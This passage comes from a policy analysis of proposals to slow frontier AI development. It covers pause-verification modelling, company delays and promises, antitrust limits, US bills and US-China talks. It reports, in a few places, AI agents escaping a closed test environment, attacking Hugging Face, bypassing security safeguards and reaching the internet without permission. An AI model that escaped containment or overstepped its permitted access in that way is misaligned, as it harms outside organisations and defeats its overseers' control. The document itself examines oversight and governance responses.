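| The follower has as much compute as the leader | 4.4 | 6.89 | Cannot start |

At half the monitoring cost, the agreement holds until month 31.8 of a planned 36-month pause. By then, a country that cheated would no longer have time to catch up before the scheduled restart. Matching safety research helps because it makes the pause safer, so both countries gain more by keeping it. An equally equipped follower needs only 4.4 months to catch up. That is too little warning for an agreement to start with the main example's monitoring, but it would be enough if monitoring cost half as much.

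In this model, a 32% chance of discovering a cheat in time is enough to make cheating no better than cooperating, and this sets the minimum level of monitoring. Cutting the cheat's chance of success from 68% to 10% at the start of the pause would take about six times as much monitoring. By Gan's formula, that would cost 5.2, more than three times what the agreement is worth to either country.

The scores, the cost of monitoring and the growth of compute are assumptions. Gan took the follower's 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, but simply assumed that the follower would also have 12 months to detect and respond to a breakout by the leader. The values that countries are assumed to place on survival and on control of AI are not based on evidence.

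The scores are also based on an assumed 10% chance of catastrophe if both countries pause and 40% if both race, while Gan's simulations of a 36-month pause give 2.3% and 80%. With the simulated risks, a race would at first be so dangerous that the leader would not restart even after catching the other country cheating. The agreement could therefore hold only from month 6.1, when safety research has made a race less dangerous, to month 10.4. If full-speed development carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, cooperation is possible only until month 0.1, because the benefit of pausing is too small to justify the monitoring.

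Month 18.9 is therefore not a forecast of how long a real treaty would last. The finding that response time shrinks is more robust, since it holds in every version of the model in which compute keeps growing and there is any time to respond. This is a particular problem for Plan A because its pause lasts 60 months. Forethought's proposal to stop adding compute would prevent the shrinkage, as would Plan A's threat to destroy new data centres if both countries believed it.

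### Who would judge a breach, and who would punish it?

In the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, an Executive Council initially made up of the United States and China would approve inspections of suspicious sites. Its decisions require consensus, so either country could formally block an inspection of itself, much as Russia used its veto to protect Syria. The draft partly avoids this problem by letting each country gather its own intelligence and act on it, but each government would then be judging a dispute in which it is a party.

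Plan A has even less procedure. In one episode of the scenario, American regulators want to ban a Chinese company's new training method and Chinese regulators think it is safe, so the two presidents bargain and threaten each other until they agree. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". One Plan A author replies that openness and mutual vulnerability would still be better than the current situation, and that the project would welcome a better procedure. The critic doubts that there is one both countries would accept.

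The evidence would often be ambiguous too. Both sides know that radar can detect a missile launch within minutes, but a dangerous training run might look like ordinary research, and experts could argue about it for weeks. If compute has grown as much as Plan A expects, even a delay of a few days could be too long.

A penalty deters only if the country threatening it would carry it out. MIRI's draft starts with diplomacy and sanctions and allows countries to escalate to disrupting a project. Sanctions might work on a small country that needs foreign chips, but they would be much less effective against the United States or China. In Gan's model, the penalty is to start racing again. That threat is credible with the chosen scores, because the cheated country gets 1 by racing and 0.6 by waiting. It is not credible when people expect a race to be almost certainly fatal.

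Plan A's penalty is harsher and therefore less credible. Forethought points out that if China destroyed American data centres after a breach, the United States would destroy China's in return. China would suffer an enormous economic loss and might still not catch up, because the Americans could already have copied their new model elsewhere. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems carry out the penalty without human approval. That would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could then wreck much of the economy. The critic of Plan A also worries that a government might use the power to destroy its rival's data centres for reasons unrelated to AI safety.

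The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2020), cited by Gan, argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can itself threaten a country's security. An inspector who can confirm that a data centre is idle may also learn how to attack it, or how its owner trains models. Gan's monitoring cost covers only money and staff, not this risk. In the main example, monitoring costs each country 27 per unit, and an agreement cannot start if it costs more than 47. Both countries would therefore refuse from the beginning if the security risk were equivalent to more than 20 in extra costs per unit.

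Better technology could reduce how much confidential data inspections expose. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes putting devices on every data cable into or out of a cluster to record a short mathematical fingerprint of the traffic. An auditor could later ask for the original data behind a fingerprint, and a separate secure facility would check it without revealing its contents. MIRI's draft similarly bars inspectors from taking data away from a training site.

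Plan A would avoid much of the problem by leaving few research secrets for inspectors to steal. But AI companies would have to give up some of their most valuable property, and the United States would lose much of its lead before knowing whether China would comply. The METR employee therefore expects governments to settle for outside auditors, who would reveal less to rivals but find it harder to tell whether a company was breaking the rules.

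## What have AI companies promised, and what have they changed?

AI companies can slow down without a treaty. By December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had each delayed some training, and Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. But much of what the leading companies have offered to do depends on their rivals or governments acting too.

### Conditional promises

In June, Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or pause if others verifiably did so, which is a prediction about its own behaviour and not quite a commitment. The condition is also hard to meet, because several well-funded companies in more than one country would have to stop on the same terms. The systems for checking that they had stopped do not exist yet, so Anthropic has not had to decide whether to pause. It acknowledged that it could pause alone immediately, but thought this would mainly change which company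 was ahead.

The employees' July open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), now has 1,386 signatories. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They argue that the world "may need the option to buy time" and does not have that option today. They do not ask for a pause, propose a specific limit or promise to change their own work.

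The signatories include Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and a co-founder of Google DeepMind. But The AI Daily Brief points out that they signed as individuals, so the letter doesn't bind their employers. The AI Daily Brief also reports that some safety advocates felt vindicated, while others thought the request was too timid. The AI Futures Project believes the US government needs almost no further preparation to require American companies to pace development.

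The letter may still help companies in an assurance game. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed it partly because it helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. A researcher at OpenAI can now see that senior people at Anthropic, Google and Meta share the worry. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

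### OpenAI's interrupted training

OpenAI slowed down after agents it was testing escaped from their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The incident became public in July, and *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not known the agents had escaped. Anthropic and Meta then found similar incidents of their own.

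At about the same time, OpenAI found that Astra, a model it had not yet released, was much better at hacking than its earlier models. By 8 August it had paused some internal work on Astra, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026). Ten days later, OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused the work because of the July incident and early evidence that Astra might reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework, the company's own safety rules.

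OpenAI stopped Astra's reinforcement training, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks and put later training plans on hold. Its safety lead, Mia Glaese, said it was "very far from everything running back to normal". Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. By December, a model with the Astra name was publicly available.

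These delays are evidence that a company will interrupt valuable work when it is frightened enough, even with rivals close behind. They also show how much depends on the company's own judgement, since OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework while applying it. Its main aim was to secure its research environment, so once it had done that, it had no reason to keep AI from speeding up its research.

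### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, Amodei proposed a plan for the whole industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei wrote that two things had convinced him: the July incident, and the speed at which AI was improving AI since about the summer. His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company gives embedded evaluators continuing access, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
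2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. That step is meant to let outsiders confirm that a company is keeping any later limits, and it does not slow anything by itself.

The third step requires China to cooperate with a country that is trying to hold it back. According to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Amodei would offer China a deal that bans dangerous uses, requires safety tests and limits the speed of AI self-improvement. He would also keep restricting chip exports, tighten security at American companies and crack down on distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of another developer's model. LawAI's subtitle recommends trading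 the restrictions for the deal.

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, all backed the September plan within hours, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips, disagreed.

Altman has since said the most. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), he argued that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves. According to EconoTimes' *Altman Says AI Training Requires an Extremely Strong Case for Human Control* (2026), he told the UN Security Council in early November that developers should put off training a model unless they can make an "extremely strong case" for human control. He did not specify, at least in any rule that binds OpenAI today, who would judge whether the case was strong enough.

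OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a 30 November essay by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposes limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people. Amodei, by contrast, is mostly concerned with how fast AI advances. OpenAI's proposal may not slow anyone down soon, because its limits would change over time and Altman and Brockman still think it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

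Google DeepMind's case is a good reason to be cautious about statements of support. On 29 November, eleven weeks after Hassabis backed the plan, the company publicly credited a leap in its Gemini models to self-improvement, the process Amodei wanted to slow, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). Hassabis had not broken a promise, because agreeing with an essay doesn't commit a company to anything specific.

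### Five principles for a law

Amodei returned on 30 November with an outline for legislation, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Congress would:

1. require a risk assessment every time a company starts training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclosure of serious incidents
2. have government agencies or licensed outsiders test models, with the power to block both releases and internal training
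3. require embedded evaluators at each company, on the model of bank supervisors
4. impose a speed limit on using new models to build the next ones
5. block the training or use of models above certain levels of capability unless safety and security have improved to match.

The second and fifth principles could slow a company much more than the speed limit could. A waiting period ends on a known date, but a regulator with the power to block training could keep a model from being built for as long as it failed the test. The length of the delay would depend on the tests, which Congress or an agency would have to write.

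None of this is a general pause. Amodei, who leads Anthropic, calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. In a June essay, the company wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of a temporary pause. These positions are compatible, but Amodei now puts much less weight on a pause than Anthropic did in June, even though the company has since done more to slow itself.

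### How the speed limit would work

The waiting period would start when a company had trained a frontier model significantly more capable than previous ones. It would last perhaps 60 to 90 days, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). During that time, the company could not use the new model to help build a better one, but people could continue the research using older models.

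The effect therefore depends on how much better the new model is at AI research. Suppose the work on the next model would take 180 days with the old model's help, and the new model can do the same work *s* times as fast. If the company has to wait *w* days before switching to the new model, the work takes

*w* + (180 − *w*) / *s* days

The table gives the result for three values of *s*.

| Speed of research with the new model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
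|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as fast | 120 days | 125 days | 140 days | 150 days |
| 3 times as fast | 60 days | 69 days | 100 days | 120 days |
| 10 times as fast | 18 days | 31 days | 72 days | 99 days |

If the new model is a modest improvement, a 90-day wait delays its successor by just a month. If the new model is ten times as fast, the same wait makes the work take more than five times as long. The rule would slow ordinary progress a little and a runaway feedback loop a lot, which is what Amodei says it is for. In this example, a successor takes at least 90 days unless the older models could have finished the work sooner.

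Companies could avoid a rule that applies only to "significantly" more capable models by making a series of smaller improvements, each just below the threshold. They could also use a model before its training officially ends. Regulators would need to define "significantly" and the end of training, and the embedded evaluators would need to see how employees use unfinished models.

An American law would also shrink the American lead over China. Amodei thinks the leading American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead. If each new model made research 1.5 times as fast, a 90-day wait would set them back a month per generation, so a six-month lead would last six generations if China kept to its own pace. If each new model made research ten times as fast, the wait would set them back 81 days per generation, and the lead would be gone after little more than two. A country acting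 alone would therefore lose the most ground when AI speeds up research the most, which is also when the speed limit does the most good.

### What Anthropic has changed

Anthropic has adopted a shorter waiting period of its own. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Lotz and Parekh describe this as an experiment, and Parekh notes that safety and security researchers may use the model from the start. In the example above, a 14-day wait delays the next model by 5 to 13 days.

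Anthropic decides for itself whether a model advances the frontier. The rule may also have no effect for some months, because the company has put off pretraining its next generation of models. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text and other data.

The table lists the main changes at the two companies.

| Company | Change | What it restricts | Position in early December 2026 |
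|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Two-week stop in reinforcement training | Training of Astra | Over |
| OpenAI | Delay in September | Training of its most powerful models | Length not public |
| Anthropic | Embedded evaluators | Nothing directly, but outsiders can check what the company does | Under way |
| Anthropic | 14-day wait | Use of a new frontier model to improve later ones | Adopted as an experiment |
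| Anthropic | Delay of at least six weeks | Pretraining of the next generation | From November until January or later |
| Anthropic | Pause in general releases | Public access to new frontier models, not the company's own use | Until its safeguards against misuse improve |

Only the 14-day wait directly targets the feedback loop. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports the pause in releases. That pause could even help Anthropic's researchers relative to everyone else's, since they can keep using models that outsiders cannot buy.

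Moving staff may slow Anthropic more than a delay would. The company had already transferred dozens of technical staff from the teams that build its models to alignment, security and related work. It is now moving more than 100 others, including some of its most senior capabilities researchers. Those teams lose their work every day, and the transfers, unlike a delay, have no end date. But the effect is hard to predict because of Amdahl's law. If AI does most of the work those people used to do, the teams they left may not slow down much.

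Constantin quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei is right that six weeks is substantial compared with the gaps between companies, but he wanted an extra year or two for safety research, and six weeks is about a ninth of one year.

Anthropic's shares, which had started trading earlier in November, rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. In September, by contrast, AI shares fell after the companies backed a joint slowdown. One morning's rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the announcement, because rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, and some buyers may have been responding to those. Still, fear of an immediate collapse in its share price is now a weaker excuse for refusing a short delay.

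Several well-known safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in recent months, some because they thought it had pushed the industry towards recursive self-improvement. Nolan reports that on the day the company's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to call for a ban on recursive self-improvement.

### Has progress slowed?

Published measurements do not show a slowdown. METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic and the *TasteVal* results both extend to October, by which time OpenAI had interrupted its training twice. But neither study was designed to measure the effect of those interruptions, and OpenAI might have progressed even faster without them.

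Anthropic's steps are too recent to have had a measurable effect. If pretraining starts in January, the first delayed model will probably not appear until later in 2027. Even then, outsiders will have trouble telling how good the model would have been without the delay, or when it would have arrived.

Anthropic expects more acceleration. It told investors on 10 November, in an amended share filing, that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI dramatically speeding up its research. The policy covers expected speedups as well as observed ones, and Anthropic said it was relying on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. The notice did not by itself slow the research, but it is useful because few companies tell shareholders that they have reached a danger level they set themselves.

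### What competition law allows

Amodei's second step has a legal problem. He wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A company can be fined $100 million or more, its managers can go to prison for up to ten years, and customers can sue for three times their losses. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to wait 90 days before using their new models for research, their customers could complain that the companies had conspired to delay better products.

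If AI companies agreed to slow down, citing safety might not protect them from antitrust law. In the 1970s, an American engineers' society barred its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978, holding that competitors may not defend an agreement by claiming that competition itself is bad for the public, because that is a question for Congress.

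Agreements about research can also be illegal. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to hold back equipment that reduced pollution, partly by agreeing that none of them would install it before the others. They settled without admitting guilt. AI companies that agreed to slow down would be delaying something dangerous rather than something that protected the public, but they might have to prove that to a judge.

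Even a public offer can cause legal trouble. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission brought a case against Valassis, a printer of newspaper coupon inserts, for signaling on a call with investors that it would end a price war if its only rival did too. Anthropic's statement that it would expect to slow down if others did has a similar form, though its subject and purpose are very different. A cautious lawyer would prefer Anthropic to address such offers to governments.

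Companies have more freedom when they act separately. Each can delay its own models, publish its reasons and hope that rivals follow, as long as the companies have not agreed to delay together. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This may work for a new kind of safety test, but it is less likely to work for a long delay, since a rival can attract customers by releasing its models sooner. American law also generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for new rules, even rules that would reduce competition.

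The simplest solution is a law that makes every company wait. Competitors would then not need an agreement, which is one advantage of Amodei's five principles over his second step. Otherwise, Congress could pass an antitrust exemption. It would have to let companies agree on how long to wait and which models to cover, and share enough about their training plans to check on each other. It should exclude prices, customers and wages, because companies that meet to discuss training schedules could easily discuss those too.

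The government already has a narrower tool. The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives companies a defence against competition claims when they follow a voluntary agreement that the government has approved and supervises. Officials used it in 2020 to let competing firms coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. To use it here, they would have to find that slowing AI research helps national defence, which would be hard to reconcile with the view that the country is in a race with China. The Act would also not protect companies from European competition law.

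### Are the leading companies protecting themselves?

Opponents see these proposals as regulatory capture, in which companies get the government to write rules that serve their own interests, for example by making life difficult for smaller competitors. In October 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called the November 2026 plan regulatory capture, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg*.

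Noah Giansiracusa doubted Anthropic's sincerity for a different reason. In June he told Scientific American that he did not think the company's proposal was "a genuine call to slow down", and that Amodei wanted to carry on at full speed. People in China also noticed that the proposal came soon after Anthropic's share filing, and Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) discusses the timing. If Chinese developers see the proposal as a sales tactic, they are less likely to believe that Anthropic would keep to an agreement.

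Amodei replied in 2025 that Anthropic sells to thousands of start-ups and has no interest in harming them. He pointed out that the California safety law Anthropic had supported exempted smaller companies. His new principles also apply only to frontier AI, so most start-ups would never have to deal with them.

That answers the complaint about ordinary start-ups but not the one about future rivals. A new company that reached the frontier would need to pay for risk assessments, outside tests and embedded evaluators, which Anthropic could afford more easily. If regulators took months to approve each training run, companies with approved models could keep selling them in the meantime. Stricter export controls would also handicap Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

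The speed limit is harder to explain as self-protection. It burdens whichever company has just trained the best model, and depending on how Congress defined "significantly more capable", a follower that only caught up might not have to wait at all. Anthropic has also begun to accept some of the burden before its rivals have to. The 14-day wait is a small sacrifice, but a company interested only in appearances would probably not have moved more than 100 people off its main product.

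A company's motive matters more for promises that nobody enforces than for the rules it proposes. A self-interested company can propose a good law, but a company that wanted only good publicity would drop its waiting period once waiting became expensive.

### Scientists and their own fields

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* include many scientists asking for restraint in their own field, as Paul Berg and his colleagues did with recombinant DNA in 1974. Berg's group put off some of their own experiments, while the AI researchers asked a government to develop tools for possible later use and kept working in the meantime. Leo Gao of OpenAI explained in a comment on the letter that no single actor is willing to stop alone. Berg's colleagues risked losing some credit to a competitor, but an AI company that stopped today could lose most of its business.

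The signatories' request also covers only automated AI development. It would not slow AI in mathematics, biology or any other science, and neither would Amodei's speed limit. Giving people more time with an open mathematics problem before an AI system solved it would require a different kind of rule, perhaps an agreement with the companies about which problems their models attempt. Such a rule would be hard to maintain once the models were on sale, because anyone who wanted the credit could use one to try to solve the problem.

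## What have governments done, at home and with each other?

A government can make every company in its territory wait, which no company can do. The US government has so far preferred voluntary arrangements. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a framework for developers to voluntarily share advanced models with the government. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, noted that the order fell short of what many experts had called for. In August the White House met the main AI companies and produced a second voluntary framework. Nolan reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) that officials kept the framework's rules private, which annoyed smaller developers.

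### The White House accord

On 29 September, after a summer in which several companies' AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which supply much of the industry's compute, did not sign. The accord's name comes from an order Trump signed the same day, in which he told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

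Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that each company should have:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company has fixed any problems
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that also checks the controls
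4. an independent committee of the board that hears from the internal teams and the auditors.

None of this limits speed. A company could satisfy all four layers while handing every step of AI research to its models, as long as its controls worked. The first layer applies during training, so a company might interrupt a run after an alarming result, as OpenAI did in the summer, but that would be the company's own decision.

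The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks credited Trump's leadership with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). Vice President JD Vance said the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

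Deutscher points out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (2026) that the companies had already adopted several of these practices. Those practices had not prevented the Hugging Face attack. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The outside auditor is therefore probably the most useful of the four layers, because executives will find it harder to ignore an outsider who also reports to the board.

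In early October, Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force (SI Force), a task force to work out what the government should do next. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). The SI Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day clock (Gold, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, 2026). It also commissioned a report on AI's risks to cybersecurity and biosecurity, and on how to keep models under control.

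The White House published the accord's first deadlines on 3 December. The six companies agreed that by 31 December they would form their internal safety teams, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. They are to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January, and aim to hold a first board review by then. SpaceX has replaced xAI, which it bought in February, on the list of companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

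A company can therefore meet the first deadline by signing a contract on December 31. An auditor who started that day and needed eleven weeks, the time METR took at Anthropic, would finish in mid-March, a month after the SI Force's 120 days end. Auditors also have to develop some of their methods as they work, because AI systems are changing faster than the techniques for evaluating them (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*).

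Even so, six companies should each have someone under contract by January who might be able to check how employees use unreleased models. Any later speed limit would require such checks.

### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed stronger measures. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills on frontier AI. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee tests of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The bills differ most in how they would treat a model that a company uses for its own research but has not released.

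| Bill | Could it slow research inside a company? | Power over releases | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Yes, by limiting how fast capabilities grow and requiring human oversight | Commerce Secretary could block a model | Discussion draft, not yet introduced |
| MONITOR Act | Only indirectly | Every advanced model would need approval | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December |
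| FRONTIER Act | Only indirectly | Government could block dangerous models, but there would be no binding federal safety standards | First version introduced in July, since revised |

Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a draft text on 2 December. Under the bill, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally. A federal testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), could require a company to accept "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or limits on research inputs such as compute. It could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim thinks would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

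In the press release *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs also promised civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Eleven days later, Amodei asked Congress for some of the same powers, but he wanted a fixed waiting period, while the draft lets officials set the size of any limit.

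That discretion is a weakness as well as a strength. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary works for the president. An administration that opposed pacing could leave the power unused, and a later one could start using it without going back to Congress.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, wrote the MONITOR Act, which would create a licensing system in which independent organisations test models before release (Targeted News Service). Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise how the administration already handles releases. If so, the government already has more influence over when companies release models than the word "voluntary" suggests, but that influence does not extend to how companies use models internally. A company waiting for a licence could keep using the model to build its successor, much as Anthropic can during its own pause in releases.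 The delay would slow research only by reducing the company's revenue.

The FRONTIER Act began with more support. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with four cosponsors from both parties. It went from discussion draft to bill in seven weeks, which the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* describes as surprisingly fast. But Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of Trahan's revised version, so the SAFE AI Act is now the only one of the three bills with sponsors from both parties.

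A fourth bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would only require information gathering. It would have CAISI track how far AI systems do AI research on their own, and the Office of Rep. Whitesides presents it as a direct response to *Pacing the Frontier*. Federal evaluators could ask companies for their internal figures on this, perhaps including the sort of evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report. This is the smallest of the four proposals, but a regulator would need those figures to set any sensible limit on pace.

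Any bill that the current Congress does not pass before it ends on 3 January will lapse. Sponsors would then have to introduce it again in the new Congress, which the Democrats will control after winning November's elections. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September, as Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

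The president could then veto them. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers, so dozens of Republicans would have to vote against their own president. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, expects the new Congress to want heavy regulation and the administration to resist it. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity* (2026), he sees this as a chance for a lighter law. Trump has not ruled out every law, and the accord leaves room for one. He would presumably be more willing to sign a bill that turned the accord's audits into law than one that let officials cap the growth of AI capabilities.

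Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after it was signed, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. If Trump signed it in March 2027, its limits on pace could begin in September 2028.

### Why the administration refuses a pause

Bessent gave the administration's reason in September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters". Two days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports both statements.

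Bessent's first claim is a prediction about China, which an agreement that both sides could verify would address. His second is harder to address, because someone who thinks losing to China would be as bad as any catastrophe has reason to race even if there is only a small chance that China would cheat on an agreement. Verification would have to be nearly perfect to remove that reason, and no existing design is that reliable.

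The administration also wants faster science for its own sake. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme to build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. The department aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. A rule that limited only AI research would not affect most of this programme, but a general pause would hold back the models it relies on.

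### Do existing laws cover research before release?

Most AI laws apply when a company offers a product. The European Union's AI Act has binding rules on safety testing and incident reporting for the most powerful models, but it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Even so, a company that intends to sell such a model in Europe must tell the European Commission within two weeks of learning that its training will pass 10^25 operations, and must assess the model's risks during development. These duties would probably not apply to a model that a company kept entirely for its own research.

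The EU also requires companies to report serious incidents. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that a serious cybersecurity breach can include a model copying itself out of its developer's systems. Such a report might lead regulators to act, but the AI Act does not limit how fast a company may improve its models.

California goes a little further on internal use. Under a 2025 law, large frontier developers must regularly send the state a summary of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Officials therefore learn about some dangers before a model is released, but the law gives them no power to stop the work.

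China, like Europe, has focused its rules on AI offered to the public. Its 2023 rules on generative AI, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (roughly, "Interim measures for generative AI services"), require companies to protect users and keep outputs within political limits, and many must register their models with the authorities. Article 2 exempts companies and research institutes that develop the technology without offering it to the public in China. Chinese officials can stop a domestic company without citing a specific rule, but no published law in China, Europe or the United States sets a maximum pace for AI research.

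### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The American and Chinese governments talk to each other about AI. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration in Britain in November 2023, which acknowledged that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". A year later Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House recorded this in its written account of the meeting. The agreement was narrow and required little of either side, because neither wanted to hand that decision to a machine.

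In September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel could be useful soon. If a swarm of American AI agents attacked Chinese computers without being told to, Chinese officials might think the attack was deliberate, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation.

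The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, is a good precedent. It limited no weapons either, and the two governments signed the partial test ban less than two months later. But a channel helps only if both sides answer, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon.

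The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

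| Subject | What American officials said | What the written accounts contain |
|---|---|---|
| General principle | Some "joint guardrails" are needed | China's account: AI "always under human control" |
| Military decisions | Humans must always be involved | Nothing |
| Speed of AI research | No announced limit | No announced limit |

Bessent may have been describing the talks accurately, since governments sometimes leave a private understanding out of a public text because it would embarrass someone at home. But an unwritten promise is weak, because each side can later remember it differently and outsiders have no text to check.

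China's phrase "human control" could mean that people must always be able to switch a system off, which most companies would accept and which would not slow anything. It could also mean that people must approve the important steps of AI research, which by Amdahl's law would limit its speed. Negotiators could therefore turn the phrase into a limit on pace by defining it in the second way.

### How Chinese officials and experts see a slowdown

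Chinese leaders have acknowledged the danger without calling for a slower pace. Xi told the Communist Party's Politburo in April 2025 that AI brings unprecedented opportunities and risks, and that China must keep it safe, reliable and controllable. That September, a national standards committee published the second version of China's *人工智能安全治理框架* (roughly, "AI safety governance framework"), which includes preventing loss of control among its principles.

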